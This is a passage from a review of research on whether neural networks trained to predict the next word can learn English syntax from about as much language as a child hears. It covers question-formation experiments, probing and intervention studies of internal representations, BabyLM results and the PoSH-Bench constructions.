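Artificial sentences lack most of what a real language contains. Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in real speech to children, taken from a collection of 9.6 million words. The networks reached a perplexity of about 20 on new text, compared with 24.4 for a 5-gram model, and did well on many minimal pairs that tested other parts of grammar.

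The networks did badly on questions. From each statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the researchers made six questions by putting "has" or "did" at the front and then deleting "has", "did" or neither from its original place. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", but the networks most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" These two differ only in the first word, so a network can choose correctly between them only by connecting "did" with "try" across the relative clause.

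Two of the six questions fit a purely structural rule. One is the correct question, and the other repeats the main auxiliary, an error children sometimes make. LSTMs preferred one of these two in 26% of cases and transformers in 27%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random.

In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions drawn from the same kind of speech. On ordinary questions, the networks almost always got the first word right. When the two rules gave different first words, the networks followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-auxiliary rule. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and put the same word first regardless of its position in the statement.

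Training the networks first to predict the whole collection of speech helped the LSTMs only slightly with questions and made the transformers worse at them. This training could have taught the networks from the rest of the language that grammar depends on structure, which they could then have applied to questions.

This is substantial evidence against the child-scale version of the sufficiency claim. The amount of text was realistic but on the low side, since American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by age three. Yedetore and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that children have a bias towards hierarchical structure. They acknowledge that another general-purpose learner might succeed, and that children also have intonation, sights and social interaction to help them. Models trained on large amounts of web text had done well on similar questions, so the result is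 little evidence against the in-principle version.

### Why some transformers found the structural rule

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) went back to the artificial sentences in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* and got much better results. Earlier studies of transformers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar types of sentence stopped improving, but Murty's team carried on for 300,000 training steps. On tasks where the earlier studies had reported less than 20% accuracy on the crucial sentences, the average rose to 80%, and several networks were nearly perfect. Networks with a medium number of layers succeeded most often, while some of the earlier studies had used very shallow or very deep ones.

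Longer training is only part of the explanation. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. All the networks trained on English questions ran for 300,000 steps. Those trained to predict every next word chose the main auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some always did. Those trained with the objective that McCoy and colleagues had used did much worse. Only next-word prediction did well on all five tasks.

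The older objective has the network read the statement but penalises only errors in its output. Next-word prediction also penalises errors on every word of the statement, so the network has to learn how statements are put together. Ahuja and colleagues also trained an otherwise similar transformer to predict only the words of the question. With the best settings they tried, it averaged 60% on English questions, and on two other tasks it could match full prediction. They found the same advantage for next-word prediction in a GRU, so the advantage does not depend on the transformer. This supports the sufficiency claim quite directly, since prediction seems to push a network towards structural rules.

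However, the training text must contain the right kind of sentence. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used next-word prediction throughout and varied which statements the network had to copy. All 50 networks failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule when none of these statements had a relative clause in the middle, like the one in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", whereas networks strongly favoured the rule when all of them had one. They argue that if relative clauses come only at the end of a sentence, nothing separates a verb from its subject, so word order is a good enough guide.

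The tense task gave a similar result. When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, most networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun if a phrase like "to the cabinet" followed the subject. As the share rose towards half, most learned to make the verb agree with the subject. Mixed training text also made the networks unstable. On questions, some switched back and forth between the rules throughout training, and each network that settled either always chose the main auxiliary or never did.

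The content of the training text may explain why Yedetore and colleagues' networks failed even though they predicted the next word. The artificial training examples used only about 70 words. Half were statements to be copied, and many of these had a relative clause on the subject, which is rare in speech to children. Yet simple language does not necessarily hinder learning. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), Mueller and Linzen found in 2023 that models learn structural rules more readily if their training begins with speech to children.

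Longer training might also have helped, but it would have weakened the comparison with children. Ahuja and colleagues' networks already went through the same 100,000 examples 24 times. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object even to the 3 to 10 passes that are usual in studies using about as much text as a child hears, because a child hears each utterance only once. Some researchers defend repeated passes on the grounds that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues point out that these researchers have not justified this assumption about how children learn syntax.

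### Why a structural rule can be simpler

It may seem odd that a network with a bias towards simplicity would prefer the main-auxiliary rule, since the first-auxiliary rule is easier to state. Ahuja and colleagues' answer is that a next-word predictor has to model whole sentences, and a grammar that uses phrases may be the simplest way to do that. They tested this on subject-verb agreement by scoring several grammars on the same training sentences:

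log P(grammar | sentences) = log P(grammar) + log P(sentences | grammar) + constant

The first term on the right is higher for simpler grammars, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the sentences better. The training sentences came from 120 patterns, such as article, singular noun, verb. All of them fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun.

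| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds phrases; the verb agrees with its subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| Adds one word at a time; the verb agrees with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| Lists all 120 patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| Lets any word follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |

The phrase grammar scores better overall than the word-by-word grammar because it needs only 38 rules instead of 63, even though it fits the sentences slightly less well. It can describe a noun phrase once and use the description for both subjects and objects. Transformers trained on these sentences also made the verb agree with its subject.

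With only 12 patterns, the grammar that lets any word follow any other had the best score, and transformers showed no preference between the subject and the nearest noun. The networks' behaviour matched the scores on both sets of sentences, but two sets are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the competing grammars themselves.

Even a network that usually picks the right auxiliary may not have settled on one rule. Ahuja and colleagues studied a transformer early in training, when it chose the main auxiliary in 30% of the crucial questions. Switching off one set of its attention heads raised the figure to 100%, and switching off another set lowered it to 0%. The network therefore contained parts that followed each rule, and both remained detectable for most of the training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the main-auxiliary rule, they could no longer find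 a part that followed the other rule. But those examples made up 9% of the training set, a far larger share than such sentences make up of what a child hears.

A network could also get a perfect score on these questions by using a different shortcut. It could ignore the first auxiliary after "who" or "that" and put the first remaining auxiliary at the front. This rule refers only to the order of words, but it gives the right answer for every question in the artificial language because each clause has exactly one auxiliary and no relative clause contains another. It would fail on "The boy who laughed can read", because it would skip "can". Yedetore and colleagues warn more generally that success on their test could come from a shortcut that nobody thought to control for, although failure is strong evidence that a network does not learn as people do.

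### Removing evidence from ordinary text

Researchers can also delete a construction from ordinary text and train a new network on what is left. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this with a 100-million-word BabyLM collection, removing phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The transformers they trained still did better than chance at telling the real pattern from altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further deletions suggested that the networks had generalised from related and more common phrases, such as "a few days".

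This is good evidence that a network can learn a rare pattern without direct evidence. But it does not bear much on structure dependence, because all the relevant words are next to each other. A network could learn the pattern by learning that "a" may come before certain plural expressions, without learning anything about how clauses nest.

Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of constructions in the same year. For example, they removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", from the training text, then tested agreement in such sentences. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, but both did about equally well on the grammar tests, and surprisingly well given what was missing. This tests structure more directly, because the network has to apply agreement across a kind of phrase that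 never appeared in that position during training. As in other agreement tests, sentences with an attractor such as "cabinet" are the most informative.

Qing Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a preference rather than a strict rule. English speakers can say "gave the boy the book" or "gave the book to the boy", and they tend to put short phrases and living things first. When the researchers removed this tendency from such sentences in the training text, the networks' preference weakened but did not disappear. The researchers also changed the word order within sentences throughout the text to vary how often short phrases came before long ones, and this general pattern could also produce the preference. The networks had therefore drawn on both direct evidence, from sentences of this kind, and indirect evidence, from word order in the rest of the text.

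Yang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of indirect evidence usually either used text written for adults, as Patil and colleagues did, or did not test the constructions central to the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. They address both problems with their own filtered training texts.

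## How grammar is represented inside the network

Two networks can give the same answers in different ways. In the artificial language of the question experiments, a network that fronts the main auxiliary and one that skips the first auxiliary after "who" produce the same questions, but only one follows a structural rule. Researchers can distinguish the two with new test sentences, if they find the right ones. Or they can examine the network's internal states, the lists of numbers it calculates for each word, as Elman did when he plotted the paths of his networks' hidden activations.

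### Finding a tree in the distances between words

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Dogs near Mary bark", "dogs" depends on "bark", "near" on "dogs" and "Mary" on "near". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Mary" and "bark" are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, while "dogs" and "bark" are one link apart. A network with access to these distances could find the subject of "bark" without mistaking the nearest noun for it.

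Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether internal states contain such distances. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property off another network's states. Theirs calculates a squared distance between the states hᵢ and hⱼ of two words:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one state from the other, multiplies the result by a table of weights B, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Hewitt and Manning adjusted B on sentences with hand-made trees until the squared distances matched the tree distances as closely as possible. They used the same B for every sentence and left the network unchanged.

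Suppose that B turns the states of the four words into these invented coordinates:

| Word | Coordinates | Squared distance to "dogs" | to "near" | to "Mary" | to "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| near | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mary | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| bark | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

For "Mary" and "bark", the calculation is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² = 3. Joining every pair at distance 1 gives the correct tree, with the links dogs–near, near–Mary and dogs–bark. Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction, and the squares then add up along a path. Real distances are never this exact, so Hewitt and Manning joined the closest pair first, then kept joining the next closest pair that was not yet connected until they had joined all the words.

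On new sentences, the distances recovered 82.5% of the links from a large version of BERT and 77.0% from ELMo, a recurrent model that reads text in both directions. Joining each word to the next gives 48.9%. States from a network like ELMo with an untrained recurrent layer gave 59.8%, so training accounted for much of the recovered tree. Neither BERT nor ELMo is strictly a next-word predictor, so these results are only indirect evidence on whether predicting the next word is enough to acquire language. The distances also do not capture the direction and type of each link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out.

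### What a probe can miss

A probe trained on hand-made trees might learn grammar from them instead of finding it in the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, in percent.

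| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on random links than on real ones, so its 92.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. This concern applies less to the structural probe, which is simple and did much worse on untrained states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on a control task is due to the probe alone. It describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite.

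A more serious problem, which control tasks do not help with, is that a network may contain information it never uses. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own explanation of the method, acknowledges that a probe shows only whether information is present in a form the probe can extract.

### Changing an internal state

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change it and see what happens to the prediction. For subject-verb agreement, the procedure could go like this:

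1. Run the network on "The boys near the car" and record its internal states. It should favour "greet" as the next word.
2. Run it on "The boy near the car", after which it should favour "greets".
3. Run it on "The boy near the car" again, but replace one part of its state with the same part from the first run.
4. Compare the predictions. If that part carries the number of the subject, the network should now favour "greet".

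This is called activation patching. A cruder method, ablation, sets part of the state to zero. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation on the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word. They switched off each of its 1,300 hidden units in turn and found two with an exceptional effect. Switching off unit 776 reduced the network's accuracy from 92% to 48% on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy". Switching off unit 988 reduced it from 87% to 54% on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

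Neither unit mattered when the verb came right after its subject. Other units also stored number, but only that of the most recent noun, which is enough in simple sentences.

The two long-range units have to keep the subject's number when another noun arrives. Lakretz and colleagues traced this to unit 1150, whose activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Unit 1150 had unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. While active, it made them keep their old content and block new input, so the plural of "cars" could not overwrite the singular of "boy". Switching off unit 1150 alone had no exceptional effect, but switching it off along with other units that tracked the depth of the syntactic tree made agreement across a noun less accurate.

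The network developed this mechanism just by predicting words in Wikipedia, which is evidence that prediction can teach a network to track structure. Transformers lack these gates, so they must track structure in another way.

### A shared mechanism for fillers and gaps

Many linguists analyse questions, relative clauses and other sentences with a fronted phrase as cases of a single dependency. If a network processes them the same way, an intervention that makes it predict a gap in one construction should also work in the others. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available next-word predictors. A full stop is a likely continuation of "I know who the man liked", whereas "him" is more likely after "I know that the man liked".

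Replacing the whole internal state would transfer everything that differs between the two sentences. The researchers instead looked for a single direction, a, that carries the expectation of a gap. If b is the state for the sentence with "that" and s the state for the sentence with "who", the intervention is:

new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

This gives b the same value as s along direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. They trained a, keeping the model fixed, until the intervention made the model predict the full stop. They measured the effect in log-odds. If "him" is 20 times as probable as a full stop before the intervention, and a full stop is 20 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 400 and the effect is the natural logarithm of 400, or about 6.

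They then trained the direction on six of seven constructions and tested it on the one left out, for example "It was the boy that the man liked". The table gives the average effects at the verb, derived from their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Fillers match if the training and test fillers are both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what").

| Tested construction | Fillers match | Fillers do not match |
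|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Left out of training | 10.8 | 6.8 |

At the verb, leaving a construction out of training made no significant difference, which is strong evidence of a shared mechanism. Transfer to two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement, was much weaker. But changing between "who" and "what" reduced the effect by about 4, although the sentence structure stayed the same. At the filler, the effects were smaller, and leaving a construction out roughly halved them. Directions trained on sentences with one clause also transferred poorly to the middle of sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

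Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that directions trained in this way generalise poorly to new vocabulary and sentence templates, so these effect sizes may partly reflect the training sentences. The main finding held in their own test, which used activation patching and so needed no training. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same three attention heads (components that carry information from one position to another) stood out across the filler-gap constructions.

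Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of these heads by up to 1.5. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, and it got better at agreement across an intervening phrase or clause. This suggests the heads help with nested structure more generally. The heads did not noticeably help with islands or negative polarity items, and the researchers found no shared mechanism for polarity items.

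Islands may work by blocking the ordinary mechanism. People usually accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds odd, although both have a gap in only one half of a phrase joined by "and". In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared people's ratings of 33 such phrases with the filler-gap effect in 25 models and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.80. In the three models they examined internally, a direction trained on ordinary questions also worked on these phrases, and it worked better the more strongly the model linked the filler to the gap.

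The three models had similar preferences but produced them differently. The direction that separated acceptable from unacceptable phrases had a strong effect in GPT-2 from early in the phrase, but little effect in the Pythia and Qwen2 models until the last verb. These results rely on trained directions, so Kumon and Yanaka's warning applies here too.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM collection. When a direction was both trained and tested on questions, its effect was about 0.8 after the model had seen 1 million words, 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. After 100 million words, a direction trained on sentences like "The author, the teacher liked" had an effect of 7.8 on questions, and one trained on questions had an effect of 6.2 on those sentences. They conclude that the model's representations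 are specific to particular items and constructions. That seems too strong, since well over half of the effect carried over.

### Units for other parts of grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences. For each set, they found the 1% of a model's units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching these units off lowered accuracy on new sentences from the same set by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. The average drop ranged from 20.9 points for a Gemma model to 0.8 for a DeepSeek model.

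The three categories of agreement (subject with verb, pronoun with antecedent, and determiner with noun) shared 15% to 23% of these units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with the rest of grammar. Some of this overlap may be unrelated to grammar, because the units that responded to just a change of noun or verb overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 sets. Grammar therefore does not seem to be located in one place in these networks, though the method could miss information spread thinly over many units.

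### Rules or graded approximations

These experiments show that networks trained to predict the next word can learn to keep track of phrases and use that information in their predictions. They do not show that a network builds and uses a complete tree for each sentence. The structural probe recovers most of the tree but does not test whether the network uses it. The interventions test use only for particular pieces of information, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, or whether a gap is expected.

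It is also unclear whether the networks have rules. A rule that links fillers to gaps should work equally well for "who" and "what", and in one clause or two, but the intervention in Pythia worked better in some of these cases than in others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model may be a noisy approximation of human grammar, or that human grammar may itself be less rule-like than linguists have assumed. The island ratings give the second interpretation some support, since people's judgements also varied by degrees with the choice of words. A nativist can answer that people have an exact rule but that memory and plausibility affect how they apply it.

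The same defence might apply to networks. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that their long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the units tracking the most recent noun interfered. If so, this LSTM had something like the distinction between competence and performance that Fox and Katzir say language models lack. The observation was informal and covered only one network, but researchers could test the explanation by switching off the units thought to interfere and checking whether errors become rarer in sentences with a misleading noun.

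## Learning from as much language as a child hears

To test whether next-word prediction is enough to acquire language from the amount a child hears, researchers have to estimate that amount and then see what a network can learn from it.

### How many words a child hears

Yang and colleagues collected three estimates of the number of words a child hears by age five. The estimates are 15 to 55 million from Betty Hart and Todd Risley (1992), 10 to 35 million from Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), and 6 to 60 million from Michael Frank (2023).

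The ranges are wide partly because some children hear far more speech than others. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) pools studies in which children wore audio recorders or head-mounted cameras, and finds an average of 1,537 words an hour from adults. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 34 million by age five. By that age, a child one standard deviation above the average would hear 58 million words, and one a standard deviation below it 20 million.

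Large models learn from far more words than a child hears. The BabyLM organisers cite Chinchilla, a 2022 model trained on 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. At the average rate above, a child would need about 200,000 years to hear that many. Newer models train on many times more.

### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

BabyLM has two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The first limit is near the bottom of the estimates for a five-year-old, and the second is well above all of them. The standard text for the larger track in 2025 was about 29% transcripts from CHILDES, 26% children's stories, 20% film subtitles and 15% Simple English Wikipedia, with adult conversation making up the rest. Entrants may use other text instead. Some of the standard text is unsuitable for children. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*,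 Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a cleaned version because an analysis had found more hateful sentences in the original than in the training text of larger models such as BERT.

Bazin and colleagues compared several winning models' scores on BLiMP, the broad test of English grammar on which individual people choose the intended sentence 89% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

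| Model | What it learns to predict | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | next words | 66 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | hidden words | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | both | 81 | 86 |
| AMLM and Simple Diffusion (2025 winners, one per track) | hidden words | 71 | 77 |

The 81% figure for GPT-BERT comes from the text of Bazin and colleagues' paper, but their table gives 71%. The lower figure is probably for a version that the organisers later retrained under stricter rules, since it is close to that version's score.

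These are high scores for so little text. OpenAI's original GPT-2 scored 82% after training on roughly 8 billion tokens, and GPT-BERT did better with 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of that year's small models scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Most of the improvement comes early. Bazin and colleagues cite a masked model trained on Wikipedia that scored 59% after 1 million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million, so the second tenfold increase added half as many points as the first. Other abilities develop later. One BabyLM task compares a model's preferred past tense for an invented verb such as "veed" with people's choices ("veeded", "ved" or "vode"). Charpentier and colleagues found that models showed no change on this task for the first 10 to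 50 million words of training, then began to improve. They suggest the models might then be moving from memorising or overgeneralising to real generalisation, but did not test this.

### Hidden words and repeated passes

The highest scores in the table do not come from pure next-word predictors. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the 2025 winner of the smaller track was a masked model, which learns by predicting hidden words, and that other strong entries combined this task with next-word prediction. GPT-BERT can train one network on both tasks because its output at each position always predicts the following token, whether it sees only the earlier words or a whole sentence with some words hidden.

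A masked model has no built-in grammar either, so its success still counts against the view that child-sized text contains too little information. But that success is weaker evidence about next-word prediction, and a masked model's situation is less like a child's. Bazin and colleagues object that people learn to produce sentences, which masked models are not designed to do. They also point out that the surprisal of next-word predictors matches people's reading times and brain activity, which suggests that people predict the next word too. On this view, GPT-2's 75% is the fairest figure to compare with people's 89%.

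However, the advantage of the other models may have less to do with hidden words than the table suggests. For the 2025 challenge, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT with three different mixtures of the two tasks, including one that was 94% next-word prediction. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that, on the 2026 leaderboard, this version scored 71.7% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while the organisers' GPT-2 scored 65.2%. The remaining 6% of training on hidden words could still matter, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings. *Looped GPT-BERT* also describes a model that scored 71.2% with only 12 million parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-2. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes another entry, with a modified attention mechanism, that scored 72.3%, the eighth-best BLiMP result among 127 entries at the time. GPT-2's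 lower score is therefore weak evidence of what another network could learn from the same text.

Repetition is a bigger problem for the comparison with children. Gul and colleagues consider it implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times. The first two editions of BabyLM did not limit how many passes a model could make through its text, and in 2024 the organisers noticed that models did better with more passes. Since 2025 they have limited the total number of words a model processes, counting repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger one, which usually means ten passes. Even these limits are generous, since a child exposed to speech at the average rate would take about 15 years to hear 100 million words and 150 years to hear a billion.

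The 2025 winners, the first under this cap, scored about ten points lower on BLiMP than the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT. Other changes may also have contributed to the drop. Only a third of GPT-BERT's text came from the standard collection. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest was synthetic text from a larger language model, which may have passed on some of what it had learned from far more words. The organisers also rewrote the evaluation software for 2025. Still, the drop suggests that the best earlier results relied partly on more repetition than any child gets.

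Scores stayed in a similar range in 2026. Wasserman and Beauchemin report that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75%, from the 100-million-word track.

### Ordering the text and adding a teacher

Children hear more complicated sentences as they get older, so many entrants have arranged the training text from simple to complex. They have ranked sentences by length, variety of vocabulary or the depth of their syntactic trees. None of these orderings has helped consistently, although one group in 2025 found some benefit for models with fewer than 200 million parameters. The lack of a consistent benefit agrees with Rohde and Plaut's finding that networks do not need to start with simple sentences.

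Ordering the training examples according to the model's state has worked better. Some entrants selected the examples that most influenced the model's predictions, and others selected those for which its predictions were most uncertain. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to grouping examples with similar influence or uncertainty, since it did not seem to matter whether the easy groups came first.

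In 2025 BabyLM also had an interaction track, in which a small model, the student, could learn from a larger one, the teacher. In the organisers' own system, the student continued the start of a text, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the rewritten text and learned to prefer it to its own version. In the winning entry, the student continued a story, and the teacher scored the result for readability, coherence and creativity. These scores were the rewards used to train the student.

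This resembles a parent rephrasing a child's sentence, so a large improvement would have suggested that such feedback matters. But the winner averaged 54.4 points on the challenge's language tests, while the plain GPT-2 trained without a teacher averaged 55.4 and the best GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. No entry in the interaction track outperformed the models in the main 100-million-word track, and for 2026 the organisers merged interaction into the main tracks. Even a large improvement would not have supported the sufficiency claim, because the teacher's feedback goes beyond prediction and the teacher was trained on far more text than a child hears.

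### Four constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate

BLiMP mostly tests core grammar, much of which is common in any text. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns constructions for which children hear little or no direct evidence. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs, to test four such constructions.

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
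| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the table will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding relates a word like "herself" to the noun it refers to, which in these sentences must be the subject of the same clause. The last construction concerns when "want to" can become "wanna". Speakers say "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", because "who" is the understood subject of "laugh".

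PoSH-Bench has 500 pairs for each of nine subtypes of these constructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine subtypes and over 95% on seven. This shows the pairs are reasonable, but it is not evidence about what a model can learn from as much language as a child hears.

Yang and colleagues assembled texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words. About three quarters of each was transcribed speech, including film dialogue and adult conversation, because children also overhear other people and watch television. The rest was simple written text, including some AI-generated stories. They made two versions of this material with the same number of sentences. One version had no sentences that gave direct positive evidence for the constructions, while the other included them at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding.

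They then trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design to predict the next word, using three sets of random starting weights for each text. The table shows the percentage of pairs these transformers got right without direct evidence, next to the percentage for a 5-gram model trained on the same 10 million words. The last column shows the result for the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of unfiltered web text.

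| Construction | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 5-gram, 10 million | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 72 | 58 | 95 |
| Question formation | 56 | 55 | 54 | 61 | 79 |
| Binding | 53 | 58 | 65 | 45 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 70 | 85 | 77 | 44 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 69 | 60 | 74 |

The transformers did better than chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks learned hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence, which challenges the assumption that such text is too poor to learn from without innate grammar.

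The 5-gram scores weaken this conclusion for two of the constructions. The 5-gram model, which only counts short word sequences, did better than the transformer on question formation and about as well on "wanna" after 10 million words, so a model can reach such scores without any knowledge of structure. The results for islands and binding are more convincing. The 5-gram model scored below chance on binding with every amount of text, while the transformer improved steadily. On islands, an LSTM trained on 50 million words without direct evidence reached 83%, more than the transformer. However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and others in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed a stricter test of two types of island.

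The transformers did slightly worse overall when the direct evidence was put back, averaging 60%, 63% and 67%. One possible reason is that many of the removed sentences were complicated, so removing them made the text simpler. Removing ordinary questions also raised the share of the remaining questions that contained "wanna". Legate and Yang had doubted that children hear enough of the crucial questions, but including such questions at their natural rate made little difference for these networks.

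Question formation remained the hardest construction. Transformers trained on any of the child-like texts scored between 52% and 56%, even with 100 million words. They stayed near chance on questions with an object relative clause, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" Yedetore and colleagues' networks, trained only on CHILDES, also failed on questions. The same type of network can do much better with more or different text, since the original GPT-2 scored 79%.

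Children improve much faster. In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children aged about three to four and a half scored 38% on question formation, and those aged about four and a half to six scored 80%. On binding, children's scores rose from 57.5% at about four to 89% at about six, whereas the transformer reached only 73% with 100 million words. The children's scores are not directly comparable with the transformer's, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys, while the transformer chose between two strings.

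### Does speech to children make better training text?

Adults talk to young children in short, repetitive sentences, which may help the children learn grammar. The evidence is mixed on whether training on such sentences also helps networks learn it.

In 2025 Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues report that both kinds of model scored 61% on BLiMP and 61% on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore does not explain why the CHILDES models had no advantage. Since 61% is not far above chance, this comparison cannot show whether a difference would emerge with more text.

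Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Padovani and colleagues. Their transformers averaged 67% on PoSH-Bench after training on 50 million words of child-like text, and 62% after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. They suggest that the studies disagree because their own text is more varied than CHILDES alone and because Padovani and colleagues concentrated on subject-verb agreement.

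But almost all of this advantage comes from "wanna", which hardly ever occurs in Wikipedia. Leaving it out and averaging the other three constructions gives these figures for transformers:

| Training text | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-like, with direct evidence | 59 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Wikipedia | 58 | 66 | 65 | 66 |

Neither child-like text nor Wikipedia is consistently better, as Padovani and colleagues also found. In Yang and colleagues' results, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 59% to 61% on question formation, compared with 52% to 55% for those trained on the unfiltered child-like text, although Yang and colleagues write that the child-like text did better. Wikipedia's sentences are longer and more complex, so these scores fit Qin and colleagues' finding that networks learn the structural rule more readily from text with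 many clauses in the middle of sentences.

Bazin and colleagues see this insensitivity as a sign that networks and children learn differently. They argue that if a network were a good model of a child, making its training more like a child's should change how well it learns. This argument is not very strong, because children also cope with many kinds of input. As Bazin and colleagues themselves mention, the children of the Tsimane in Bolivia learn their language despite hearing very little speech addressed to them, so a network that copes with varied input resembles a child in this respect. Bazin and colleagues reply that all children at least learn from speech and not from encyclopedias, so the share of speech should matter even if the share addressed to children does not.

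### Giving a small network a head start

If an ordinary transformer cannot learn language from as many words as a child hears, one with a suitable inductive bias might. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases on their 10-million-word text.

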